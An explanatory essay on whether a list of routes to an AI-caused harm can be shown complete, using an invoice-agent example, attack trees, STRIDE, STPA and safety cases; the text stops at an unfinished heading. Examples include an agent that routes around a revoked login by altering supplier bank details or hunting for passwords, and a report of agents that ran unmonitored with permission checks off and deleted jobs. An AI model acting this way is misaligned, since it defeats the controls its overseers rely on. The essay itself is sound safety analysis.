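# How to establish that every route to an AI threat has been listed

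## What a complete list of routes means and how much depends on it

People who judge whether an AI system is safe usually start by listing the ways it could do harm. Developers often then notice that every entry on the list depends on one thing, such as a password or a skill that the system lacks, and conclude that the harm cannot happen without it. That conclusion follows only if the list is complete, and there is no accepted way to show that a list is complete.

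Arguments of this kind are easiest to inspect when they appear in a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.) The nuclear and aviation industries used safety cases before AI developers took an interest in them. A safety case has four parts: objectives, which define "safe enough"; arguments that the system meets them; evidence for those arguments; and a scope, which is the range of conditions under which the case holds. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the argument, so a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise. In principle, then, a gap in the list of harms counts against the developer even if no reviewer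 can say what is missing.

### A payment the company should not make

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can operate other software on its own, to help with its invoices. The company wants to rule out the possibility that the agent makes it pay money it should not pay. Its safety team finds three ways this could happen. The agent could enter a new payment to an outside account, raise the amount of a payment that is waiting for release, or approve a false invoice for goods that nobody delivered.

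Each of these is a route, meaning a sequence of steps by which a stated actor (the agent) could bring about a stated harm (the wrongful payment). Many authors call this a "pathway". All three routes start with the agent logging in to the finance system, so the login is a shared component, which is a capability, resource or step common to every listed route. The team now makes a necessity claim, that the harm cannot occur without the component, and takes away the agent's login.

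Some weeks later the agent, which also maintains the supplier directory, changes one supplier's bank account number. When a genuine invoice arrives from that supplier, a clerk looks up the account in the directory, logs in to the finance system as usual, and pays. The money is lost even though the agent never accessed the finance system.

The bank-details route does involve a finance login, but it is the clerk's, and the team blocked the agent's. If the team had written "somebody must log in to the finance system", its necessity claim would have held, but it would have been useless because the company cannot take the login away from everybody and still pay its bills. Necessity claims are sensitive to this sort of wording, so it helps if a reviewer asks whose access, or whose skill, the claim is about.

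The team had also relied on the claim that its list contained every route to the harm within a stated scope, though it probably never wrote this completeness claim down. The claim was false even though the scope was narrow (one agent, one company, one kind of harm).

### The example as an attack tree

Security engineers draw lists like this as attack trees. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, sets out the basic form. The attacker's goal stands at the top. Below it come the steps that would achieve it, joined by OR where any one branch is enough and by AND where the attacker needs all of them. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) illustrates the AND condition with a cyberattack that yields somebody's PIN only if both of its steps succeed. The payment example comes out as follows:

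- The company pays money it should not (OR)
  - New payment (AND): the agent has the finance login; the agent enters a payment to an outside account
  - Raised amount (AND): the agent has the finance login; the agent changes a payment that is waiting for release
  - False invoice (AND): the agent has the finance login; the agent approves an invoice for goods that nobody delivered
  - Bank details, missing from the team's tree (AND): the agent can edit the supplier directory; the agent replaces an account number; staff pay the supplier's next invoice

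In Schneier's procedure, you mark the steps at the bottom as possible or impossible and then work upwards. An AND node is possible only if all its children are possible, and an OR node is possible if any of its children is. In the team's tree without the bank-details branch, once the company withdraws the login, "the agent has the finance login" becomes impossible, so all three AND nodes become impossible, and so does the goal. Adding the bank-details branch makes the goal possible again, even though the other branches haven't changed.

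The calculation correctly showed that the goal is impossible in the tree. The mistake was to infer that the goal is also impossible in the company. That inference holds only if the OR node at the top has every child it should have, and nobody can determine that by studying the tree.

Schneier's first example of an attack tree is for a safe, which thieves can open by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting through the metal, or installing the safe badly so that it opens easily later. He calls the tree incomplete and asks how many other attacks the reader can think of. To build a tree, he recommends listing all the attacks you can think of, asking someone else to add more, and repeating the process, possibly over several months. He concedes that the analyst may still have forgotten one. Engineers who study accidents use a similar diagram called a fault tree, with a system failure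 at the top and its causes below. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) warns that a fault tree is "not a model of all possible system failures" and covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic. The finance team missed the bank-details route because nobody had thought of it, not because anyone had judged it unrealistic.

Fault trees are still useful, because they can be very good at showing what follows from the branches they have. Stamatelatos and colleagues credit fault trees, and the wider method of probabilistic risk assessment to which they belong, with finding weaknesses that some of the best safety engineers had missed.

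The tree can also be checked against a formal model of the system, if somebody first supplies one. *Is my attack tree correct?* (2017) describes the system as a set of states and transitions, gives each node of the tree a goal stated in those terms, and defines when the tree is correct with respect to the system. A tree that contains every route the model can express has relative completeness, but it may still miss routes that exist in the world. If the company's modeller had included the finance system but left out the supplier directory, the three-branch tree would have been complete relative to the model, and the company would have lost the same money. The doubt is now about whether the model, rather than the tree, leaves something out. This can still be progress, since it is easier to check which databases an agent can write to than to list everything it might do with them.

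### What the argument needs

Stripped of its details, the team's reasoning has this form, with C for the shared component:

1. Every listed route needs C.
2. The list contains every route to the harm.
3. So the harm cannot occur without C.
4. The company has blocked C.
5. So the harm cannot occur.

The argument's form is valid. Anyone can check that the listed routes need C by going through the list, and an engineer can test the block. But the necessity claim covers all routes, so a single route that does not need C refutes it, however improbable or expensive that route is. The argument therefore depends on the completeness claim, which is also the easiest line to leave out. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) records surprise at an argument that went straight to necessity, because safety engineers commonly list hazards and pathways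 first. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming inability case looked for this kind of gap because, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), credible pathways that do not need the two capabilities the case treats as necessary would weaken its foundation.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, state the completeness claim explicitly. Their template is for arguing that an AI system creates no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the capability. They break the risk down into risk models, each made up of a threat actor, a means of attack and a target, and argue about each separately. They add a side-claim that the breakdown is adequate, and do the same at the other levels of the argument. To support the choice of risk models, they suggest citing risk modelling by authoritative third parties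 or having outsiders validate the developer's own. Further down, they claim to have covered every relevant aspect of the test tasks and every key reason why a test might understate what the system can do. They leave these side-claims as assumptions without evidence, though readers can at least see where the assumptions are.

One of Goemans and colleagues' side-claims is true by definition. They first divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, where novel means not conventional, so the two classes cover every attack. A division into classes that do not overlap and together leave nothing out is called a partition. The class of novel attacks is a catch-all, equivalent to an entry for "any other route". A catch-all makes a list logically exhaustive without identifying the routes it covers. The finance team could have added one too, such as "any other way of causing a wrongful payment".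 Its list would then have been complete, but the clerk would still have paid the wrong account.

A catch-all is still useful for marking where the argument needs a different kind of evidence. Goemans and colleagues accept that novel attacks may be impossible to foresee, so for that branch they ask for monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case when monitoring turns something up, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. They also list two defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a step in a safety case): harm could arrive faster than anyone monitoring can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw their own product.

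For conventional attacks, they say the developer should evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, the ones that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if the system cannot manage even those, another area of high concern is unlikely. This argument doesn't require a complete list, which makes it more plausible, but the list must include the easiest route. In the payment example, that route was missing. Overwriting one field in a directory takes less skill than operating a finance system, so the agent's poor score on a test of finance software skills could have reassured the company without showing whether the agent could use the route that cost it money.

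Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, weaken the claim differently. Their standard inability argument begins with a red team, a group of people or AI systems that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red team identifies strategies for causing the harm, designs tasks that stand in for those strategies, and shows that the AI system fails the tasks even after training aimed at them. The argument also depends on the premise that the red team is competitive enough with real users and the AI systems at finding strategies. Clymer and colleagues expect this premise to be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy.

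Still, a premise about the searchers is easier to study than a premise about everything they did not find. The important quantity is search power, the probability that a search would have found a missing route if there was one. If the finance team had asked a colleague to look over its list for ten minutes, and the colleague had found nothing to add, the company would have learned very little. It would have learned more if a fraud investigator with access to every system the agent can write to had searched for a week and found nothing.

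### How much a missing route costs

A false necessity claim can still be a decent guide to action. If nearly all the wrongful payments would have gone through the agent's login, the company was right to withdraw that login. How much protection remains depends on the unlisted share, the part of the total risk that runs through routes not on the list. This share has little to do with the number of routes missed. The finance team missed one route out of four, but the unlisted share could be one per cent or ninety.

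Putting numbers on this belongs to what Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call risk estimation. They pair it with scenario building, the work of laying out the steps from a source of risk to a harm, and hold that neither is sufficient without the other. A simple formula shows how the two interact. Let u be the unlisted share, b the fraction of attempts through C that the safeguard stops, and d the fraction of stopped attempts that then succeed by an unlisted route. Set the risk before the safeguard at 1. Then:

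remaining risk = (1 − u)(1 − b) + u + d·b·(1 − u)

The term (1 − u)(1 − b) covers attempts that go through C and get past the block. The term u is the risk that does not go through C, which the block does not affect. The term d·b·(1 − u) covers attempts that the block stops but that later succeed another way.

This example uses illustrative values of u = 0.2 and b = 0.95. Someone who trusts the list sets u and d to zero and expects a remaining risk of 0.05, a twentyfold reduction. With u = 0.2 and d = 0, the listed routes contribute 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the unlisted ones 0.2, so the remaining risk is 0.24, roughly a fourfold reduction. Raising d to 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.38, which brings the remaining risk to 0.62. The safeguard then removes well under half of the risk, even though it works as designed.

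The formula simplifies to 1 − b(1 − u)(1 − d). The safeguard's benefit is the product of three fractions: the share of the risk that the list covers (1 − u), the share of that risk that the block stops (b), and the share of the stopped risk that stays stopped (1 − d). The benefit therefore can't exceed the smallest of the three. At u = 0.2, even a perfect block reduces the risk at most fivefold. If d = 0, improving the block from 0.95 to 0.999, which may be very expensive, lowers the remaining risk from 0.24 to 0.20. Keeping the block at 0.95 but finding half of the unlisted risk, and stopping it equally well, lowers the remaining risk to 0.145.

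| Unlisted share u | Remaining risk with b = 0.95, d = 0 | Remaining risk with b = 0.95, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 (17-fold reduction) | 0.53 (1.9-fold) |
| 0.05 | 0.10 (10-fold) | 0.55 (1.8-fold) |
| 0.2 | 0.24 (4.2-fold) | 0.62 (1.6-fold) |
| 0.5 | 0.53 (1.9-fold) | 0.76 (1.3-fold) |

The formula is crude. It treats every wrongful payment as equally bad, so "risk" is best read as the expected number of such payments. It also assumes that a stopped actor succeeds at most once more, which leaves out long campaigns. Its inputs are also hard to obtain. Testing the block can measure b, but u concerns routes that nobody has written down, and existing statistical estimates of missing routes rest on their own assumptions. The formula is most useful for working out how small u and d must be for a claimed reduction to be true. For the company to get even a tenfold reduction from a block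 that stops 95 per cent, the unlisted share must be no more than about 5 per cent, and d must be close to zero.

### Accidents and adversaries

In the table, the d = 0 column changes a great deal as the unlisted share grows, but the d = 0.5 column hardly changes between shares of 0.01 and 0.2. Which column applies depends on whether the actor looks for another route after a failure.

If the agent is merely careless and sometimes enters the same payment twice, taking away its login stops the double payments. The agent has no reason to try another route, such as the supplier directory, so d is about zero. But if the agent is trying to take the money, because somebody planted instructions in an email it read or because its training gave it aims that nobody intended, it will treat the refused login as an obstacle to get around, and d may be anywhere up to 1.

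The two cases have separate traditions of analysis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts nuclear engineering with cybersecurity. Nuclear engineers use fault trees to trace an undesired event back to its root causes, and event trees to follow the consequences of initiating events forward. Cybersecurity specialists take the attacker's point of view and ask what there is to steal and where the defences meet the outside world. Touzet and colleagues reserve the term threat modelling for risk modelling in which an adversary intends the harm, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that people in frontier AI sometimes use it for any study of how an AI system might harm society.

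Schneier's example of a safe shows how an attacker responds to a safeguard by switching to another route. In an attack tree with prices, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the attacker picks that one. The cheapest attack on the safe that requires no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, at $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the price of the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, which Schneier says is presumably the cost of hiring thugs to make threats. If the tree had omitted the threats, the owner would have thought the safe was now four times as expensive to open, rather than three. Schneier makes the same point about PGP, an email encryption program. Its users worried about the length of the encryption key, though an attacker could far more easily install something on the victim's computer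 to record keystrokes.

Past incidents are therefore a poor guide to the share of risk that comes from unlisted routes. While the finance login is available, an agent that wants money may have no reason to use the supplier directory, and the records will contain no losses by that route. Its share of the risk is then close to zero until the company withdraws the login. Against an adversary, past frequency matters less than whether there is an unlisted route that the adversary can find and is able to use.

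AI agents can also fall between the two cases. If an agent is told to get an overdue supplier paid by Friday but is refused the finance login, it may try the directory, write to the clerk or look for somebody else's password, all without ill will. For the purposes of d, this agent counts as an adversary because it keeps searching after the refusal. The company also has some influence over d, since an agent that it suspends after the first refused login gets no second attempt, while one that only receives an error message can keep trying without limit.

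### An open problem

Safety researchers say they do not know how to establish completeness. Goemans and colleagues end their 2024 template with questions for further research, including whether the developer has identified all the relevant risk models and how many ways of running the tests are enough. They say it is hard to assert that any safety analysis is complete because frontier AI systems are opaque, people can put them to open-ended uses, and the range of actions they can take is very large. They call dealing with this uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

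Buhl and colleagues, writing the same year, considered it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario of a widely deployed general-purpose system individually. Simple arithmetic supports this view. An agent with ten tools that takes six steps, using one tool at each, can follow a million different sequences, not counting the different ways it can use each tool. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases may have to narrow their scope, for example to one application at a time.

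Some routes are missing from a list even though somebody knows them. Goemans and colleagues note that attack methods may remain unpublished for national security reasons, and they propose that developers work with governments to fill that gap. Developers also cannot count on reviewers to catch an omission. Clymer and colleagues repeat a warning from Leveson, a critic of safety cases, that safety arguments often leave out important threat models and that evaluators may not notice.

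As of the end of 2025, the publicly available examples of AI risk scenarios were helpful but "not yet comprehensive", according to Touzet and colleagues. Most examples covered a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and they did not usually trace the whole chain from the source of risk to the harm. Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases cannot replace a full set of scenarios, because their purpose is to argue that a system is safe, not to map every route to a harm.

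In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues published a survey of open problems at each stage of AI risk management, and completeness comes up repeatedly. Taxonomies of AI risks can reduce blind spots, but the researchers repeat a caution from others that taxonomies may also give a misleading sense of completeness. Many databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which may reflect what attracted public attention, and no record of past incidents can cover an event that has never happened. Ziosi and colleagues therefore list as unsolved how to account for unknown risks, how to identify events without precedent, and how to make risk models "sufficiently comprehensive".

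Ziosi and colleagues also sort each problem by type. They label the comprehensiveness of risk models a lack of consensus, rather than a failure by developers to do what experts agree on. This means there is no agreed procedure that a reviewer could fault a developer for skipping, or that a developer could cite to defend a list. They do not claim that their own list of problems is exhaustive, and they warn against taking a short entry as a sign that an area is in good order, since researchers may have explored it too little to say what the problems are.

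## Fixing the scope and dividing the possibilities so that gaps show

An omission is easier to see when the list of routes is built from something with countable parts, such as the ways a payment can be wrong or the pieces of software involved. The person making the list asks about each part in turn, and a part with no answer stands out. The finance team instead wrote down the routes that came to mind, and a list made that way looks the same whether it lacks one route or twenty. Any method based on parts needs a stated scope first, because a list can only be complete relative to a scope.

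### What the scope has to state

The scope of a completeness claim needs to specify at least five things: the harm and the threshold above which it counts, the actor, the resources the actor can use, the boundary of the system, and the period. The finance team never wrote down a scope, but the middle column of this table is a fair guess at what it would have been. Widening the scope in any row adds routes that the team had no reason to list.

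| Item | The team's scope | A wider scope | A route that now belongs on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and threshold | A single wrongful payment above £10,000 | Wrongful payments that add up to more than £10,000 | The agent adds £50 to each of 250 invoices |
| Actor | The agent alone | The agent and anyone who can send it an invoice | A fraudster hides instructions to the agent in the text of an invoice |
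| Resources | The permissions the company gave the agent | Anything the agent can find on the company's network | The agent finds a clerk's password in a shared file |
| System boundary | The finance system | Every system that staff consult before they pay | The agent replaces an account number in the supplier directory |
| Period | One working day | Until the end of the year | The agent enters a false payment dated next month |

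Whether a scope includes the bank-details route depends on its period as well as its boundary. The agent edits the directory on one day and the clerk pays weeks later. Even if the boundary includes the directory, a one-day scope includes the route only if the day refers to the agent's act rather than the loss, so it helps to check which is meant.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) has a scope much like the one in this table. It argues that the company, which develops the Claude models, has adequate safeguards against people who want a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It sets the threshold at significant help and defines the actors as individuals or groups with a basic scientific or technical education. It counts only harm beyond what such people could have done with the tools of 2023. Anthropic expects them to need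 dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it provisionally leaves threats that need less contact with the model out of its main analysis.

Anthropic also declines to claim completeness. It commits to finding the "most salient and high-likelihood paths" to harm and putting significant obstacles in their way, and it considers and rejects a reading of its standard that would cover every path. A missing route therefore refutes the claim only if the route is likely. This seems a reasonable promise, but it makes the claim depend on someone's judgement of likelihood, and Anthropic admits it is unsure how likely the threats are relative to one another.

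The boundary is probably the item that causes the most trouble. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which draws on experience with safety-critical systems such as flight controls, lists narrow boundaries among the causes of failure in complex systems. In these cases engineers consider the equipment, or in AI the algorithm, and leave out the people and organisations around it. Hazards lie in the environment, so one cannot judge a component without knowing where it will be used. For this reason the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own. A general-purpose AI model has no settled environment, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that much of the hazard analysis must fall to the people who build applications on it. If they are right, a model developer can claim completeness at most for the uses it can describe.

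### Dividing the outcomes

Either the agent enters or approves a wrongful payment, or it does not, so these two classes cover every wrongful payment. All three of the team's routes fall in the first class. The bank-details route falls in the second, which is a catch-all for everything else. The second class still has some use, because it can lead the team to ask how the agent could cause a payment that it neither enters nor approves. It would presumably do so through somebody who relies on what it has written, and a team that asked this would have started to look at what clerks read before they pay.

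A better partition divides wrongful payments by what makes them wrongful. The questions, in order, are whether the company owed anything, whether the money went to the right account, and whether the amount was right. Leaving aside the date, the company should make any payment that passes all three, so every wrongful payment fails at least one. Classifying each wrongful payment by the first question it fails puts it in only one class.

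| How the payment is wrong | Routes on the team's list |
|---|---|
| The company owed nothing | New payment; false invoice |
| The company owed money, but it went to the wrong account | |
| The money went to the right account, but the amount was wrong | Raised amount |

The middle row is empty. Perhaps the harm cannot happen that way, or perhaps nobody has looked, and the team now has to find out which. The method is attractive because the team needs no special imagination to see this gap.

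The table covers every outcome, but the team wanted a list of every route. Once the bank-details route is in the middle row, the row looks finished, even though the agent could also send money to the wrong account by writing to tell the clerk that a supplier has changed banks. The table doesn't show whether a row holds all of its routes or only one. The method also requires a harm defined precisely enough to divide into a complete set of cases, such as "a payment the company does not owe". A harm as vague as "serious damage to society" would need a catch-all row for "other".

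Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 contains a list of this kind. The list covers ways someone could get lasting help from a Claude model with a known chemical or biological weapon, despite the company's classifiers, which are separate AI models that check inputs and outputs and block dangerous answers. There are eight variants. In three of them, the person uses a jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards, which is publicly known, discovered by that person, or obtained from someone else. In three others, the person exploits an exemption that Anthropic has granted to a trusted customer, steals the model, or uses a copy that someone else stole and spread. Anthropic redacted the seventh. In the eighth, the person gets significant help without doing any of the above.

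The eighth variant is a catch-all that makes the list exhaustive. Anthropic's example is somebody who asks innocent-looking questions on related subjects. Anthropic considers this variant unlikely because it designed the classifiers to limit such tactics, but that reasoning assumes the classifiers are running.

### Going through the system piece by piece

Security engineers more often start from a diagram of the system than from a division of outcomes, as did the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming inability case, whose model had eleven components. The best-known method is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. The name is made up of the initials of six types of threat:

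- Spoofing: pretending to be someone or something else.
- Tampering: changing data or code without permission.
- Repudiation: doing something and being able to deny it afterwards.
- Information disclosure: exposing data to those who should not see it.
- Denial of service: making the system unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining permissions one should not have.

In the common "per element" version, the analyst draws a diagram with four types of element and checks each element only for the threats that apply to its type. All six threats apply to a running program, but only spoofing and repudiation apply to a person or outside organisation. Tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to stored data and data in transit, and some versions add repudiation for stored logs.

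A small diagram of the payment example has two programs (the agent and the finance system), two parties outside the software (the clerk and the supplier), one data store (the supplier directory) and five data flows. The flows are invoices from the supplier to the agent, entries from the agent to the finance system, edits from the agent to the directory, account numbers from the directory to the clerk, and payments from the clerk to the finance system. There are 12 questions about the programs, 4 about the outside parties, 3 about the data store and 15 about the flows, or 34 in all. One of them is whether anybody could tamper with the supplier directory, so a team that works through all 34 at least has to consider the route that cost the company its money.

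If the team leaves the directory off the diagram, it never asks the three questions about the directory or the six about the flows in and out of it. The team can answer the other 25 conscientiously and fill every cell in the table without noticing the omission, because STRIDE shows gaps only for elements on the diagram.

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA, goes through commands instead of components. The analyst first states the losses to avoid, then draws who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. Leveson and Thomas, in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), give four ways in which a command, or "control action", can be unsafe. Each has a counterpart in the payment example:

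- Nobody gives a command that safety requires. No one tells the clerk to telephone a supplier whose bank details have changed.
- Someone gives a command that causes a hazard. The agent replaces a correct account number with a false one.
- A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The clerk releases the payment before the supplier has confirmed the change.
- A command stops too soon or lasts too long. The agent was given write access for a week's clean-up of the directory and still has it months later.

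The analyst then works out how each unsafe command could come about. This approach suits the payment example, in which nothing broke. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe that complex systems often fail because components that each work correctly interact in unforeseen ways, and they recommend methods like STPA for finding these interactions. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who used STPA to find previously unrecognised hazards in the organisations around each of two machine-learning systems, one that monitors drug prescriptions and one that recognises faces for the criminal justice system.

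A safeguard can also introduce new failures that either method must cover. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aircraft's electronics bay, where engineers who add a fire suppression system must then consider what happens when it fails. A list of routes made before the safeguards were added therefore doesn't describe the current system.

### How much analysts miss with a method in hand

*A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well 57 computer science students in the last year of a master's degree identified threats with STRIDE. The students worked in teams to apply the method to the design of a software system, and the researchers compared the threats each team reported with a reference analysis. On average, 81 per cent of the threats a team reported were real (precision), and a team reported 36 per cent of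 the real threats (recall). The teams found about 1.8 valid threats an hour.

Most of what the students wrote down was right, but they missed nearly two-thirds of what they should have found. A reviewer who checks a list entry by entry measures precision and may come away impressed, because this check doesn't reveal missing entries. The students also had the design in front of them, and what they missed was within the model. Anything the model left out would add to the number of omissions.

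The participants were students, and professionals would probably do better, although the study did not measure by how much. But recall of all the threats that existed may have been lower than 36 per cent, because a threat that the researchers also overlooked could not count as a miss. The number of missed threats also does not show how much of the risk went unlisted.

There is evidence that structured analysis helps identify hazards from frontier AI, but very little on what it misses. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) took a scenario from an existing safety case sketch, in which a developer must prevent an AI agent it uses internally from doing harm within the company. He drew the control structure, derived a list of unsafe control actions and traced a selection of them back to possible causes. He found causal factors that a less structured analysis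 might miss, and he proposes STPA as a complement to developers' existing methods or as a check on their coverage. But he analysed only one scenario and had no reference list to compare his results with, so the study gives no recall figure. It does suggest that STPA could be run on an existing list, with little effort, to see whether anything new turns up.

### Every route that the model can express

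*Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner, Haines and colleagues, 2002) showed that software can list the routes an attacker could take. The user describes the machines in a network, the connections between them, each machine's weaknesses, and a set of elementary attack steps, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. The user also specifies an outcome that must never happen, such as an intruder gaining full control of a particular machine. A model checker, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach, then finds every sequence of steps that leads to that outcome. Together, these sequences form the attack graph.

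The program can also find a smallest set of attack steps whose removal blocks every sequence. This is a rigorous version of the finance team's reasoning. Within the model, the result proves that every attack must use at least one of those steps, and no route is left out because someone failed to think of it. However, the graph can become large even for a small network. When the researchers added a few machines and attack steps to their small test network, its graph grew to nearly 6,000 nodes.

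The graph is still complete only relative to the machines, connections and elementary steps that people supplied. If a weakness is missing from the library of steps, no sequence in the graph will use it, however long the computer runs. Two well-known cases from computer security show how serious such an omission can be, even when the model is good and experts have checked the work.

The first concerns Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected network, it and the router exchange four messages, called the "handshake", to confirm that both know the password and to agree on an encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the handshake secure. Twelve years later, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) described an attack on it, now known as KRACK, that affected practically every device that used Wi-Fi.

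The attack did not exploit any error in the proof. The proof showed that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity, and both statements remain true during the attack. But the model left out the moment when a device starts to use the agreed key, so it could not represent a device doing this more than once with the same key. In real devices, starting again with an old key resets counters that the encryption depends on. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) later included this step in its model and proved that the repaired protocol resists such attacks. This result is stronger than the earlier one, but it is also relative to a model.

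*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Horn and colleagues, 2019) describes Spectre, a family of processor weaknesses that researchers disclosed in January 2018. A processor's specification states what each instruction does to the values in registers and memory. Engineers check designs against it, and programmers rely on it to keep one program's secrets from another. It does not cover the traces that a computation leaves elsewhere in the chip, which can affect how long later operations take. Modern processors save time by starting work they may not need and discarding the results if they don't need them. The discarded work does not change the values that the specification covers, but it does leave traces, and under some conditions a program can infer secrets from them.

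Researchers had known since the 1990s that timing can give secrets away, but the model everybody used to decide whether a processor was correct did not include timing. Researchers can at least state what a proof leaves out. In 2013, Murray and colleagues proved that seL4, a small operating system kernel, keeps information from leaking between programs, and stated that the proof did not cover leaks through timing. When Spectre appeared, a reader of that paper would have known that the guarantee did not cover it.

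Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has been caused by software that failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that did not cover some hazard. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of a fault in a single sensor. The industry checks software against its requirements so well that the remaining failures come almost entirely from gaps in the requirements. AI developers, whose checking is much weaker, should expect failures both from gaps in the requirements and from systems that don't meet them.

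### A channel that nobody had listed

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap of this sort in its own safeguards, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, people hired through outside vendors talk to the models and rate their answers. From May 2025, when the company first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. The traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have detected.

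Most of the items fit the 2025 scope. A person with some scientific training who took a job with a vendor and questioned a model for months matches the actor Anthropic had described, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have been hired. The boundary was wrong, and Anthropic now writes that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

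The eight variants from February cover this route, but probably only through the catch-all. A contractor on an unprotected channel needs no jailbreak, exemption or stolen model, and Anthropic's own statement makes it unlikely that the redacted variant describes this case. The list was exhaustive, but Anthropic had called the catch-all unlikely because classifiers would blunt any such attempt, and this channel had no classifiers.

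Anthropic then searched the stored conversations for signs that anyone had used the gap. The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 examined every human turn and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short.

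That last reason is weaker than it sounds. The figures work out to more than 2,600 exchanges per person, and somebody could spread a long project over many short conversations. Anthropic makes a similar point elsewhere in the same document when it explains why it wants to keep customers' data for 30 days. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the steps of a weapons project may look harmless one at a time and be recognizable only in sequence. The search is decent evidence that nobody misused the channel in an obvious way.

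In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic wrote that it periodically inventoried its deployed models "across different surfaces" to check that it could still provide its safeguards. It also sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and compared what each blocked. Neither check revealed the gap in time for that report. The test could not have revealed it, even if the feedback platforms run on Anthropic's own service, because a working classifier would have screened any test prompt that lacked the internal-use flag.

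An inventory could have worked with two changes. First, it would have had to start from records unrelated to safeguards, such as vendor contracts and the accounts that can send prompts to a model. A list of every group with access would surely have included 50,000 contractors, and an entry identifying them would have made the label "internal" look odd. Second, someone would have had to test each channel as its users experience it, with the flag on. A cruder check needs no test prompts. The company could compare the number of requests its models answer with the number its classifiers examine, and ask about the difference. This check also uses a partition, into examined and unexamined traffic, and the company can measure the total instead of having to imagine every case.

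The reports of flagged traffic also contained a clue. Some people on the platforms had the job of provoking dangerous answers, yet the channel reported nothing because of the flag. If an inventory records the number of alarms for each group, a zero for this group should attract attention.

Channels are easier to list than routes because listing them doesn't require knowing how anyone would make a weapon. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers would reject, could do catastrophic harm, and claims that this threat modelling is sufficient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) disagrees, because having dealt with eight foreseen dangers reveals little about an unforeseen one. He is readier to accept such a list for weapons, whose production may have a fixed set of bottlenecks. The classifier gap suggests a limit to this,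 because even if the production steps are fixed, the ways of reaching a model that would help with them change whenever a company signs a contract or adds a flag.

Anthropic concludes that other gaps like this one are now more likely than it had thought. Its report contains another possible example, which ai.rud.is describes. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran unmonitored and with permission checks switched off. An inventory based on the logs would have included none of them. Anthropic found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs.

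## Asking experts for the routes that are missing

The finance team could have found the missing route by asking the clerk who paid the wrong account or a fraud investigator how a payment could go astray, but it asked neither. The clerk looks up account numbers in the supplier directory every day, so she would probably have mentioned it. A fraud investigator might have thought of the directory too, because changing a supplier's bank details is an old trick.

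Expert elicitation means collecting judgements from knowledgeable people by a fixed procedure that records who said what. It can supply what a diagram lacks, such as how staff really do their work, what fraudsters have tried elsewhere, and which parts of the system the diagram omits. Experts seem to be much better at naming another route than at saying whether any are missing, so a good procedure spends most of their time on naming routes.

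### An order of work

For the payment example, the procedure could run as follows:

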